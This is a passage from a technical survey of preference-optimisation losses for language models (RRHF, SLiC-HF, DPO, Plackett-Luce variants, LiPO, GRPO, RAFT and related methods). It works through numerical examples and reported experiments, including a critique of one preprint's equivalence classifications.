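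The ranking terms act directly only on the responses in the training pairs, so in principle a policy could satisfy every pair while moving most of its probability to poor text outside the data. Without a reference model in the score, the imitation term has to keep the policy close to good text. The same group's follow-up to SLiC-HF dropped this term without a significant loss in quality, so early stopping and the choice of data can sometimes be enough to prevent the problem.

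In RRHF the imitation term also has to create a lead for the best response, since a tie satisfies the ranking term. A small calculation shows that it can recover the strength of a preference too. Suppose A and B are the only possible responses, each has ten tokens, and the loss imitates whichever one a given person preferred. Imitation alone gives A a probability of q, because it copies the observed frequencies. The ranking term pulls this slightly towards a tie, and the full RRHF loss is lowest when the probability of A is

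q − (1 − q) / 10

That is 0.56 when q = 0.6 and 0.989 when q = 0.99. The leads in total log-probability are 0.24 and 4.50, fairly close to the logistic loss's 0.41 and 4.60. In this case, the policy gets all its information about how strongly people prefer A from the term that doesn't fit the pairwise form.

The balance depends on response length. If the responses had one token each, the ranking term would be ten times as strong, and A would lead only if more than 75% of people preferred it. The calculation also leaves out all other possible texts, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its size in a real model.

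When a set has more than two responses, imitation separates only the top response from the rest. RRHF's loss penalizes the second-best response for scoring below the worst one, but once their scores are equal, the loss doesn't push them apart except through shared weights.

SLiC-HF's imitation term carries preference information only when its target is the winner of a comparison. When the target is a human-written reference, the term does not depend on the preference labels, so it can only anchor the policy, and δ sets the size of the winner's lead over the loser.

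### A synthetic test of the SLiC-HF loss

Dumoulin and colleagues tested the direct variant of SLiC-HF on a small problem with a known answer. Each "response" is a number between −10 and 10, and a synthetic annotator compares pairs of numbers by the Luce choice rule. The annotator's implicit distribution has a narrow peak at −2.5, with 40% of the probability, and a broad peak at 2.5, with the other 60%. A small neural network learns from the comparisons, starting from a wide bell curve centred on zero.

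They show that a reward model trained with the logistic loss on 32,768 such comparisons closely reproduces the annotator's distribution. For SLiC-HF, they tried margins δ of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, each with imitation weights λ of 0 and 1. This problem has no fine-tuning data, so they used samples from the starting model for the imitation term.

The learned distribution changed with both δ and λ. Dumoulin and colleagues describe the effect of δ as smoothing that varies across the distribution, and explain that δ bounds the difference in log-probability between any two numbers. Setting λ to 1 pulled the result towards the starting model, as they expected.

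The derivation above predicts this dependence on δ. The narrow peak is 2.7 times as high as the broad one, a difference of 0.98 in log-probability, so the annotator prefers −2.5 to 2.5 about 73% of the time. For that pair alone, the hinge would set the difference to δ for each δ from 0 to 2, so it would match the true value only if δ were about 0.98. At δ = 0, the ranking term is the same as RRHF's without length normalisation, and it is zero for a completely flat distribution.

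Their claim that δ is a bound is too strong for longer chains. In the three-response case with preference rates of 90% and δ = 1, the best lead of A over C was 2. In the synthetic problem, most pairs drawn from the tails have nearly certain outcomes, so the learned differences could also exceed δ there.

The experiment confirms that the SLiC-HF loss does not recover preference strengths the way the logistic loss does. The evidence consists of plotted curves for a one-dimensional problem, so it cannot show how much this matters for a language model, where few pairs have repeated labels.

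### Cyclic labels

RRHF ranks responses by a reward model's scores, so its rankings cannot form cycles. SLiC-HF's pairwise ranker may produce a cycle by ranking A over B, B over C and C over A. As with DPO, no potential can satisfy all three labels, but the training loss is still potential-based because its margins are differences of per-response scores.

Only a three-way tie minimizes the logistic loss on such a cycle, but the SLiC-HF hinge loss can be just as low without a tie. With δ = 1, equal scores give a loss of 1 on each pair, for a total of 3. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give losses of 0, 0 and 3, which also total 3.

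SLiC-HF's knockout tournament keeps these contradictions out of the data for a single post. Every comparison eliminates one candidate, so the compared pairs never form a loop, and some set of scores can always satisfy them. But when the preferences are cyclic, the winner depends on the draw. Suppose A, B and C form the cycle above and all three beat D. C wins the tournament if A meets B in the first round, A wins if B meets C, and B wins if A meets C. The direct variant has no such safeguard, so human comparisons of several summaries of the same post could contain a loop.

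A potential can also fail to represent comparisons that don't form a cycle. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated two annotators, one who liked iced coffee and one who liked hot coffee, and pooled their choices. The trained model favoured lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator enjoyed. They found the same pattern with a language model and two synthetic annotators, one who preferred short sentences and one who preferred long ones. The trained model produced medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator's own model did. That experiment used the logistic loss with length-normalised log-probabilities, which are RRHF's scores, so replacing RRHF's hinge loss with a logistic loss would not solve the problem.

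### Gaikwad's verdicts on the two methods

The September 2025 version of Gaikwad's preprint lists RRHF as reducible to its normal form if the penalties are additive and the reference is fixed. It does not list SLiC-HF. The revision lists both methods as reducible and gives each its own hash, which places them in separate classes. Neither version derives these classifications from the loss functions the two methods actually use, so the checks below apply the preprint's stated rules to those functions.

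The 2025 version includes a worked example of RRHF, the one with a margin of 0.41 used earlier to illustrate additive penalties. It starts from two log-probabilities, −1.20 and −1.70, subtracts two "ranking penalties" from each response's score, and applies the logistic loss. In RRHF itself, the ranking penalty is the amount by which a worse response outscores a better one. This amount depends on both responses, so it cannot be part of either one's score. The example also leaves out RRHF's length normalisation, hinge and imitation term.

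Gaikwad then converts the example to DPO with a reference adjustment of zero. The conversion works for the logistic loss in the example, but applying it to RRHF would change what RRHF learns. When people split 60 to 40 on a pair, the logistic loss is lowest at a margin of 0.41, while RRHF's ranking term is lowest at a margin of zero.

The revision has three main requirements: the margin must be a difference of potentials, the weights may depend only on the prompt, and the function applied to the margin must be strictly monotone. Several methods that it lists as reducible break at least one of them:

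| Method | Conflict with the revision's rules |
|---|---|
| RRHF | The hinge is flat for all margins above zero, and the imitation term is not a margin |
| SLiC-HF | The hinge is flat for all margins above δ, and the imitation term is not a margin |
| IPO | The squared loss falls up to its target and then rises |
| LambdaRank | The weights differ between pairs from the same prompt |

Strict monotonicity seems to be the wrong requirement for f. The definition of a pairwise potential-based objective puts no condition on f, and the equivalence between GPO losses and the KL-regularised problem doesn't depend on one either. If Gaikwad dropped the requirement, IPO and the two ranking terms would qualify, but if he only relaxed it to allow flat stretches, the ranking terms would qualify and IPO would not.

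The other conflicts would remain. LambdaRank, an older ranking method, weights each pair by how much swapping the two items would change a ranking metric. The revision itself proves that if two pairs from one prompt have different weights, the weight cannot depend only on the prompt. The imitation terms would also remain outside the form, so "reducible" can describe only the ranking parts of RRHF and SLiC-HF.

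RRHF and SLiC-HF belong in separate classes. In the earlier example, a 10-token response has a total log-probability of −6.9 and a 40-token response has −20.4. The revision makes potentials comparable by subtracting their average. This gives the two responses potentials of 6.75 and −6.75 under SLiC-HF, and −0.09 and 0.09 under RRHF, so SLiC-HF ranks the shorter response higher and RRHF ranks the longer one higher.

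Methods in the same class can have different stationary points and different global optima, even when they have the same canonical potential and strictly monotone functions, so the claim to the contrary in the revision is wrong. For example, the logistic and exponential losses are both strictly monotone, but when 60% of people prefer one response in a pair and 40% prefer the other, the logistic loss is lowest at a margin of 0.41 and the exponential loss at 0.20. The proof sketch fails because the direction of the gradient depends on how steep f is at each margin, not only on the signs of the margins.

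The 2025 version reports one training test of equivalence, between PPO and DPO, and none for RRHF. The PPO and DPO models made the same choice on 99.7% of pairs.

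## Losses that depend on the whole set of responses

RRHF's ranking term splits the six ranked responses to each prompt into 15 pairs and scores each pair by its own margin. Other methods let the rest of the set affect training. They may fit the whole ranking with one likelihood, weight each pair by its two responses' ranks, rescale rewards by their spread within the group, or train only on the winning responses. Each of these violates a different part of the definition of a pairwise potential-based objective, though some of the violations can leave the link with RLHF intact.

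### The Plackett-Luce likelihood

The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. A person picks the best response from the whole set, then the best of those left, and so on, each time with a probability proportional to the exponential of the response's reward. If y₁ … y_K are the responses from best to worst and s₁ … s_K their scores, the loss is

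L = Σₖ [log(exp sₖ + exp sₖ₊₁ + … + exp s_K) − sₖ]

With two responses, this is the logistic loss. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and a person ranks them in that order. The model gives a 67% chance of picking A first and a 73% chance of then picking B over C, so the ranking has a probability of 49% and the loss is 0.72. The three pairwise logistic losses at the same scores add up to 0.75.

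Rafailov and colleagues derived a ranking version of DPO by using DPO's score in this model. The term β log Z(x) cancels again, because every response in a choice shares it. The loss therefore has an implied reward, and the policy that minimises the loss is the KL-regularised optimum for that reward. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of ranking losses for language models, notes that the DPO paper includes no experiments with this version.

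The loss depends only on score differences, so it passes the shift test. But it isn't a sum over pairs. For three responses with scores a, b and c, it is

L = log(eᵃ + eᵇ + eᶜ) − a + log(eᵇ + eᶜ) − b

Let p_A, p_B and p_C be the softmax shares, so that p_A = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ + eᶜ). Differentiating log(eᵃ + eᵇ + eᶜ) by each score in turn gives

- by a: p_A
- then by b: −p_A p_B
- then by c: 2 p_A p_B p_C

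Only one term of L contains all three scores, so differentiating L once with respect to each score eliminates all the other terms. At equal scores the result is 2/27, or about 0.074. In a sum over pairs, each term contains only two scores, so differentiating with respect to the missing one gives zero. This holds for any smooth function of two scores, with any weights on the pairs.

The hinge loss has no derivative at its corner, but the test also works without derivatives. Setting each of the three scores to 0 or 1 gives eight combinations. The test adds the losses for combinations with an odd number of 1s and subtracts the others. In a sum over pairs, each term depends on only two responses, so changing the third response's score changes whether the term is added or subtracted but not its value. The terms therefore cancel and the total is zero, whereas the Plackett-Luce loss gives 0.068.

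A third response can therefore change how strongly the loss separates the other two during training. When A, B and C have equal scores, choosing A as the best pushes B's score down with a force of 0.33. If C's score rises by 2, that force falls to 0.11, because C now has most of the probability. With a sum of logistic losses, the pair A and B would push B's score down with a force of 0.5 in both cases.

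Under Plackett-Luce, the probability that A ranks above B depends only on their two rewards. In the example it is 73%, the Bradley-Terry probability for a reward gap of 1, whether or not C is in the set. With plenty of data that follow the model, fitting whole rankings and fitting pairs therefore recover the same reward differences. Any advantage of the listwise loss has to come from limited data or from preferences that don't follow the model.

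In search ranking, the Plackett-Luce loss is called ListMLE. Gaikwad's *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, the revised preprint discussed in the previous section, lists ListMLE as reducible to operations on a pair's margin. It is not reducible in this way, because any composition of those operations is a function of two scores, and ListMLE has a nonzero mixed third derivative in the scores of three different responses.

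### PRO

Song, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained language models with a loss of this kind in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*. They started from contrastive learning, where a model learns to pick one correct item from many, and noticed afterwards that their formula resembled Plackett-Luce. Their method, PRO, uses RRHF's score, the average log-probability per token, so its potential has no reference model. It also adds an imitation term on the top response, with a weight of 0.05(l − 1)² for a ranking of l responses, which gives 0.05 for two responses, 0.2 for three and 0.8 for five.

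The basic loss uses only the order of the responses. To account for the size of the reward gaps, Song and colleagues rescale the scores. Within each choice, they multiply each rejected response's score by its reward gap to the chosen response, and the chosen response's score by the largest of these gaps. They describe the multipliers as inverse temperatures.

This variant fails the shift test. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. In the term for choosing A, the multipliers are 2 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. If the policy gives all three responses an average log-probability of −1, the probability of choosing A is 21%. If all three fall to −2, that probability drops to 11%, even though the differences between them haven't changed. Without the multipliers, it would be 33% in both cases.

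The multipliers thus reward the policy for raising all the scores together, which overlaps with the effect of the imitation term. Song and colleagues report that the multipliers helped a great deal without the imitation term but only somewhat with it, and this overlap may be part of the reason.

The PRO experiments on Anthropic's dialogue data suggest that the quality of the added responses matters more than the length of the list. "Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment" trains LLaMA-7B and scores its replies from 0 to 100 with a reward model that was not used to rank the training data. SFT reached 48.8, and PRO with the dataset's two replies reached 55.4. Adding a third reply from Alpaca raised the score to 58.7, while adding one from ChatGPT raised it to 68.0. ChatGPT scored 68.5. The gain from adding ChatGPT's replies can't be credited to the listwise loss alone, because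 those replies probably ranked first in many of the lists, and the imitation term trains the model to copy the top-ranked reply directly.

### One response against the rest

Some later methods keep only the choice of the best response and drop the ranking of the others. The loss is then

−log[exp s(y⁺) / (exp s(y⁺) + Σ exp s(yᵢ⁻))]

where the sum runs over all the rejected responses. It contains the same three-score logarithm, so with two or more rejected responses it isn't pairwise either.

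Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, argue for this change on grounds of safety. When every response except the best is harmful, a full ranking loss still teaches the model to prefer the milder harmful responses to the worse ones. The gradients bear this out. With three responses at equal scores, the forces are:

| Loss | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce, full ranking | up 0.67 | up 0.17 | down 0.83 |
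| Logistic loss on all pairs | up 1 | 0 | down 1 |
| Best against the rest | up 0.67 | down 0.33 | down 0.33 |

The full ranking loss pushes the second response up at this point, which is undesirable if that response is harmful but may do no damage if the responses are ordinary answers of mixed quality.

Zou and colleagues also object that the Plackett-Luce loss treats all rejected responses alike. That is only partly true, because the loss pushes each one down in proportion to its softmax share, so the responses the policy favours most are pushed down hardest. But it does ignore how good each response is. HPS instead gives more weight to rejected responses whose rewards are close to the best one's. To save memory, it samples a single rejected response at each training step, whereas a full ranking loss has to process every response to the prompt.

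For m prompts with n responses each, the learned policy's distance from the ideal one is provably at most of order n/√m with HPS, compared with n²/√m for the Plackett-Luce loss. These are upper bounds, so the real gap between the methods could be smaller. HPS is designed to increase the reward margin between the best response and its closest rival, and on Anthropic's dialogue data it raised the average margin by 89% over DPO, IPO and other methods. However, the text it generated received about the same rewards as theirs.

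Listwise likelihoods are still in use. *STAIF* (2026), a method for teaching models to follow complex instructions, uses the same probability that the best response ranks above all the others, computed with DPO's score.

### LambdaRank and position-dependent weights

The Plackett-Luce loss gives up the sum over pairs. LambdaRank keeps the pairs but lets the whole list decide how much each one counts.

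In web search, a mistake at the top of the results matters more than one further down, and measures of search quality reflect this. Discounted cumulative gain (DCG), for example, divides the value of each result by a number that grows further down the list. *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions* (Burges, Ragno and Le, 2006) explains why a model can't learn from such measures directly. The measures depend on the model's scores only through the sorted order, so their derivatives are zero or undefined.

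LambdaRank therefore specifies the gradients without first writing down a loss. It takes the gradient of the logistic loss for each pair and multiplies it by how much DCG would change if the two items swapped places. *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* (Burges, 2010) reports that an ensemble of rankers using the decision-tree version of LambdaRank won one track of Yahoo's 2010 ranking challenge.

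LiPO-λ, the method that Liu and colleagues recommend, applies these weights to DPO's scores:

L = Σ Δᵢⱼ log(1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))), over all pairs with ψᵢ > ψⱼ

Δᵢⱼ = |Gᵢ − Gⱼ| · |1/D(τᵢ) − 1/D(τⱼ)|

Here ψᵢ is a quality label between 0 and 1, and Gᵢ = 2^ψᵢ − 1 is the gain. The position τᵢ is response i's current rank by the policy's scores, and D(τ) = log(1 + τ) is the discount.

Suppose A, B and C have labels of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A's score is 2 and C's is 0, while B's falls from 3 to 1 during training, so that B drops from first place to second. With logarithms to base 2, the weights are:

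| Pair | B first, A second, C third | A first, B second, C third |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| A over C | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| B over C | 0.17 | 0.04 |

The margin between A and C stays at 2, but that pair's weight almost quadruples because B has moved. This cannot happen in a pairwise potential-based objective, whose weights depend at most on the prompt.

The weights also raise the question of whether these gradients belong to any loss at all. Let gᵢ be the gradient for the score of response i. A set of smooth gradients comes from a single loss exactly when

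∂gᵢ/∂sⱼ = ∂gⱼ/∂sᵢ

for every i and j, because both sides would be the same second derivative of that loss. While the order of the responses stays fixed, the weights are constants and the condition holds. Trouble arises when two responses change places and the weights jump.

A loop through the scores, like the cycle test for margins, shows the problem. Suppose A and B are almost level at 2, with A just ahead, and C is at 0. Raising C to 1 increases each logistic loss involving C by 0.186. The two weights on C's pairs add up to 0.442, so the weighted loss rises by 0.082. B then edges past A, which changes the total weight on C's pairs to 0.275, so lowering C back to 0 reduces the loss by only 0.051. When A edges past B again, every score is back where it started, but the gradients imply that the loss has risen by 0.031, which is impossible for a continuous loss.

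The LiPO-λ formula avoids the contradiction only because its value jumps when two responses swap places, and the gradients used in training don't include the jumps. Training can still work well, and Liu and colleagues cite later theoretical work that justifies the method. But one can't characterise the trained policy by setting the gradient of a single smooth loss to zero, as one can with DPO.

### Results for LiPO

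Liu and colleagues tested the losses on Reddit summaries and on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogue data. The policy, a T5 model with 770 million parameters, generated eight responses to each prompt, and an 11-billion-parameter ranker compared every pair. Each response's label was its average probability of winning.

These averages keep information that a ranking loses. The labels 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 give the same ranking as 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, but LiPO-λ weights the pair of best and worst responses about 50 times more heavily in the first list if their positions are the same in both.

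The table gives win rates over the SFT target texts, in per cent, with the ranker and PaLM 2-L as judges:

| Loss | Reddit, ranker | Reddit, PaLM 2-L | Dialogue, ranker | Dialogue, PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error between score and label | 49.4 | 39.9 | 57.6 | 22.0 |
| Softmax, weighted by labels | 75.4 | 58.6 | 73.2 | 28.9 |
| Logistic loss on all pairs | 88.5 | 67.1 | 91.1 | 44.8 |
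| Plackett-Luce | 88.3 | 67.1 | 90.6 | 43.3 |
| LiPO-λ | 90.6 | 68.3 | 92.6 | 47.9 |

The Plackett-Luce loss did no better than the logistic loss on pairs, so treating the list as a whole brought no benefit by itself. The softmax loss, which also depends on the whole list, did much worse. Liu and colleagues explain that this loss suits data where a few items are relevant and the rest are not, such as clicks on search results, whereas a model's own samples are all more or less plausible.

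LiPO-λ came first in every column. With PaLM 2-L as judge, it leads by about 3 points on dialogue, well outside the margins of error of about 1 point, and by about 1 point on Reddit, where the intervals overlap. PaLM 2-L gives the fairer comparison because the ranker supplied the labels and chose the checkpoints.

Human raters preferred LiPO-λ more clearly on summaries than on dialogue. On summaries, they chose its output as best in 40% of cases, against 19% for the pairwise loss and 16% for Plackett-Luce. On dialogue, the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%. With an 11-billion-parameter policy and PaLM 2-L as judge, LiPO-λ led the better of the two alternatives by 1.4 points on Reddit, slightly more than with the smaller policy. On dialogue, it led by only 1.0 point.

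A further test used human rankings of three responses from the OpenAssistant dataset. LiPO-λ won 27.1% of comparisons and the pairwise loss won 25.5%, but the test set had only 155 prompts, so the difference is two or three prompts.

Unlike the pairwise and Plackett-Luce losses it beat, LiPO-λ uses the label values, so its advantage could come from the labels and not from the positions. Liu and colleagues checked this by holding one factor of the weight constant at a time, and the full weight worked best on both datasets. With the position factor held constant, the loss is a weighted sum over pairs, so the full weight's better performance is the most direct evidence that the positions help. LiPO-λ was also the only method that kept improving steadily as the lists grew longer. Longer lists require more computation, because the number of comparisons rises with the square of the list length.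 Liu and colleagues used only fixed sets of responses and left sampling from the policy during training to later work.

### Ranked-choice models

An annotator who sees five responses may be able to name the best one or two but not order the rest reliably. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) builds losses for this kind of feedback from choice models, which economists use to predict what people pick from a set of options. Its framework, RCPO, takes any suitable choice model, uses DPO's score as the reward, and maximises the probability of the choices in the data.

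With the multinomial logit model, the loss is the Plackett-Luce loss cut off after the first k choices. The other main example, Mallows-RMJ, depends on the order of the rewards but not their size. A response's probability of being chosen is proportional to φᵈ, where d is the number of responses in the set that rank above it, and φ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how inconsistent people's choices are for that prompt. With φ = 0.5 and three responses, the probabilities are 57%, 29% and 14%, however much better the best response is than the others.

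When the annotator names only the winner y_w, Tang and Feng arrive at the loss

−log φ(x) · Σ σ(s(yᵢ) − s(y_w))

where the sum runs over the other responses. It is a smoothed count of the responses that outscore the winner. Despite the paper's title, it is also a sum over pairs. The function of the margin is f(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(m)), and the weight is −log φ(x). Provided that the estimate of φ depends only on the prompt, the loss has the pairwise potential-based form in the strong sense. Feedback on a whole set does not require a loss that depends on the whole set.

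The function f levels off for badly misordered pairs. At a margin of −4, its slope has magnitude 0.02, compared with 0.98 for the logistic loss. A wrong label on a pair the policy ranks confidently therefore does little harm, which fits Tang and Feng's suggestion that the model is robust to noise.

The top-k version is still a sum over pairs, but its weights vary within a prompt. With five responses and the top two known, the pair of the first and second responses has a weight of 4, and each pair of the second and a lower response has a weight of 1. No term compares the first response directly with the bottom three. Unlike LambdaRank's weights, these come from the annotator's ranking and stay fixed as the policy changes, so the gradients are those of a single loss.

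Tang and Feng trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own responses, ranked by a reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions, GPT-4.1-mini compared the results with answers from GPT-4-Turbo:

| Method | Feedback | Win rate | Win rate with length control |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairs | 40.2% | 41.2% |
| DPO, all pairs implied by the top two | top 2 of 5 | 38.5% | 33.0% |
| Multinomial logit | best of 5 | 48.1% | 41.3% |
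| Multinomial logit | top 2 of 5 | 47.7% | 40.1% |
| Mallows-RMJ | pairs | 48.7% | 39.3% |
| Mallows-RMJ | best of 5 | 51.2% | 39.2% |
| Mallows-RMJ | top 2 of 5 | 53.0% | 42.0% |

Mallows-RMJ with the top two responses beat DPO by 13 points in raw win rate but by less than 1 point after length control, so longer answers seem to account for much of the gain. It also scored higher on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems (37.2% against 32.6%), but Tang and Feng report no length-controlled figure there.

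Most of the raw gain came from changing f from the logistic loss rather than from adding responses, since Mallows-RMJ already reached 48.7% with pairs alone. Increasing k beyond two didn't help. With five responses, the raw win rates for k from 1 to 4 were 51.2%, 53.0%, 52.6% and 51.1%, all within the noise of one another.

In these experiments, DPO on all the implied pairs trailed the multinomial logit version by 7 points with length control, and it also trailed DPO on single pairs. In the LiPO experiments, by contrast, the logistic loss on all pairs matched the Plackett-Luce loss. The reason for this conflict isn't clear, because the models, data and judges all differ. On two other base models, Mallows-RMJ with the top two responses had the highest raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2. But DPO had the highest length-controlled win rate on Gemma-2-9B, and SimPO scored highest on Arena-Hard with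 Mistral-7B.

### Automated search over losses and weights

LambdaRank's weights were designed by hand, and other rules might suit other tasks better. *AutoPref* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) searched for such rules automatically. It split an objective into a program f, which takes one pair and returns its loss, and a program g, which takes the whole set and returns the pair's weight. The total loss is a weighted average, so raising one pair's weight lowers the share of all the others.

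A language model proposed the programs. The search first looked for f with all weights equal, then froze f and looked for g. Before any training run, each candidate had to pass a few checks. For instance, swapping the two solutions in a pair had to reverse the signs of the gradients, and rescaling all the costs had to leave the loss unchanged. Candidates that passed were trained briefly, once from a fresh policy and once from a partly trained one.

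This work was on combinatorial optimisation, not language models, and its policies planned delivery routes and factory schedules. According to Gu and colleagues, the discovered objectives beat the best hand-designed ones on all four types of problem they tested. It is unknown whether the approach would carry over to language models. A route can be scored exactly, but a response's quality is scored by a fallible judge, and a search over set-dependent weights could end up exploiting the judge's errors.

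### Group normalisation in GRPO

GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method behind DeepSeek-R1, samples a group of responses to each prompt and uses the group in place of PPO's value model. Each response's advantage is

A = (r − μ) / σ_G

where r is its reward, μ is the group's average reward and σ_G is the standard deviation.

Gaikwad gives an example with four responses whose rewards are 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. If the group contains only the first two, the average reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so their advantages are 1 and −1, a difference of 2. With all four in the group, the average is 0.425 and the standard deviation is 0.438, so the advantages of the first two are 1.31 and 0.40. The difference between them falls by more than half, to about 0.91, although their rewards have not changed. (The preprint rounds the standard deviation to 0.45 and gets 0.89.)

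Gaikwad calls these differences margins, but they aren't margins in the sense of the earlier losses, since they contain rewards and not the policy's scores. They act as weights. For the first update after sampling, and leaving aside clipping, the KL penalty and any adjustment for length, GRPO increases Σ Aᵢ log π(yᵢ | x). The advantages in a group sum to zero, so with n responses this equals

(1/n) Σ (Aᵢ − Aⱼ)(log π(yᵢ | x) − log π(yⱼ | x)), over all pairs

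To this approximation, the objective is a sum over pairs, passes the shift test and uses a linear function of the margin. It falls outside the form because its weights differ between pairs from the same prompt, as the reward gaps do, and the weight on a single pair depends on the other responses in the group.

Dividing by the standard deviation has odd effects in small or lopsided groups. In a group of two responses with unequal rewards, the advantages are always 1 and −1, even if the rewards are 1.00 and 0.99. In a group of eight responses, where a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the advantages of correct and wrong answers differ by 2.0 when four are correct and by 3.0 when only one is.

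The division is also the reason the other responses affect a pair's advantage difference. Gaikwad lists RLOO, a related method, as group-dependent alongside GRPO. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other responses but doesn't divide by the spread. The advantage difference for a pair is then n/(n − 1) times the reward gap, where n is the group size, so if the group size is fixed, it doesn't depend on the rest of the group. For rewards of 1.0 and 0.6, the difference is 0.8 in any group of two and 0.53 in any group of four.

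### Selection gates in RAFT, ReST and RSO

RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) and ReST (reinforced self-training), both from 2023, use a reward model to select training responses. RAFT samples several responses to each prompt, trains the policy to imitate the one with the highest reward, and repeats the process with the updated policy. ReST also samples from the policy, but it keeps every response whose reward exceeds a threshold. It then raises the threshold over several rounds of training on the same samples.

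RSO is the method in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, the follow-up to SLiC-HF. It tries to obtain preference pairs from the KL-regularised optimal policy before that policy exists. The optimum is the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β), so one can sample from the SFT model and accept each response with probability

exp((r − r_max) / β)

where r_max is the highest reward, in practice the highest among the samples. For the rewards in the GRPO example and β = 0.5, the acceptance probabilities are 100%, 45%, 25% and 9%. A reward model then labels pairs of accepted responses, and the policy trains on them with a logistic or hinge loss.

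RSO's gate only decides which pairs enter the dataset. It depends on the whole set of responses, since finding one with a reward of 1.2 would lower the acceptance probability of the response with a reward of 1.0 from 100% to 67%. But once a pair is in the dataset, its loss depends only on its margin. Gaikwad therefore places RSO in the same class as DPO, and Liu and colleagues describe its contribution as a better source of preference data. The common practice of keeping only the best and worst responses from a list is the same kind of gate.

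With the logistic loss, the best policy is the same whichever pairs pass such a gate, as long as preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the policy is flexible enough, and the passing pairs link all the responses. The gate still affects how accurately a limited dataset can determine that policy. With the hinge loss, the best policy can depend on how often each pair is compared. In the earlier example, where A beats B 60% of the time and both usually beat C, the lowest hinge loss left A and B tied. If people compared A with B twice as often as the other pairs, A would lead B by 1.

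RAFT's loss includes only the highest-reward response to each prompt. For one prompt, the loss is −log π(y_best | x). If there are four responses and the best has a reward of 1.0, that response has a weight of 1 and the other three have a weight of 0. If the policy then samples a fifth response with a reward of 1.2, the fifth has a weight of 1 and the previous best drops to 0. In a sum over pairs, the fifth response would add four pairs and leave the existing six unchanged. RRHF's imitation term selects the best response in the same way.

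RAFT's gate looks like RSO's if RAFT is described as ordinary SFT on a filtered dataset. But after filtering, RSO uses a loss on margins, while RAFT uses the log-probability of a single response, which fails the shift test. ReST's loss also fails the test when it trains by imitation, but with a fixed threshold, a better response does not displace the others. For example, at a threshold of 0.5, ReST keeps responses with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6, whatever else the policy samples.

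Imitating selected responses never directly lowers the probability of a bad response. This avoids the damage that Wang and colleagues saw when RRHF's ranking loss made reasonable text less likely, but it also leaves unused the information in the rejected samples, which gave SLiC-HF its advantage over further SFT on the best samples.

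## How far training moves the model from its starting point

Preference training can move a policy so far from its starting model that its text gets worse in ways the training signal doesn't measure. PPO limits this drift with a KL penalty on responses the policy has just generated, and DPO builds the reference model into its score. SLiC-HF and RRHF don't compute a reference model's probabilities. To limit drift, they rely on an imitation term and on the flat region of the hinge loss, where a pair contributes no gradient. RRHF also samples its responses before training starts.

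| Method | What limits drift | Where it acts | Drift it penalises little or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | KL penalty | The policy's own samples | Loss of variety |
| DPO | Log-ratios in the score | Labelled pairs | Equal falls in both responses of a pair |
| SLiC-HF | Imitation term, flat region | Imitation targets, labelled pairs | Some probability on very odd text |
| RRHF | Imitation term, flat region, fixed samples | Highest-reward responses, ranked pairs | Some probability on very odd text |

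The imitation term and the KL penalty measure drift in opposite directions, although Zhao and colleagues describe them as doing a similar job. PPO penalises KL(π ‖ π₀). If the imitation targets are samples from the reference model, the imitation term equals KL(π₀ ‖ π) plus a constant. If training raises the total probability of some class of bad text from one in a million to 10%, PPO's divergence is 1.06, while the imitation term rises by 0.11. If the policy instead drops responses that make up half of the reference model's probability and keeps the rest in proportion, PPO's divergence is 0.69, while the imitation loss on the dropped responses grows without limit.

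In practice, SLiC-HF's regularization term trains the policy to imitate human references or the best samples, so it pulls the policy towards those texts rather than towards the SFT model itself.

### The argument that RRHF needs no KL term

PPO subtracts β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] from each response's reward. Yuan and colleagues argue that this term matters for PPO because its sampling model keeps changing, whereas RRHF samples only before training, so "the KL term degenerates". When RRHF samples, the policy and the starting model are identical, so the log-ratio is zero for every response and subtracting it would not change the ranking.

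That is correct at the moment of sampling. But PPO recomputes the penalty as the policy changes, while RRHF has no term that measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point once updates begin. Fixed samples prevent only one cause of drift, the exploitation of the reward model seen in the online runs.

The RRHF experiments fit this narrower claim. In those online runs, a KL coefficient of just 0.01 was enough to bring perplexity back to a reasonable level. When Alpaca was trained on fixed samples that included its own, its perplexity stayed between 13.7 and 14.8, close to its initial 14.3. But LLaMA's perplexity jumped after training on fixed samples from diverse beam search. Yuan and colleagues attribute this jump to LLaMA's lack of instruction tuning.

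Perplexity is a weak substitute for KL divergence because it measures how well GPT-2 predicts the text, not how far the policy has moved. The film-review model that repeated one sentence had normal perplexity. Yuan and colleagues warn that repeated rounds of sampling and training may over-optimise the reward model. Their main runs lasted only three passes over the data, with a learning rate that fell to zero, and such a short schedule limits drift under any loss. Sampling before training therefore reduces the need for a KL penalty but may not remove it.

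### Equal margins at different probabilities

Suppose the preferred and rejected responses have log-probabilities of −40 and −42, and later in training −60 and −62. Both have become about 485 million times less probable, yet the losses on the pair are the same:

| | −40 and −42 | −60 and −62 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin in log-probability | 2 | 2 |
| SLiC-HF hinge, δ = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO loss, β = 0.1, both −41 under the reference model | 0.60 | 0.60 |
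| Imitation term on the preferred response, λ = 1 | 40 | 60 |

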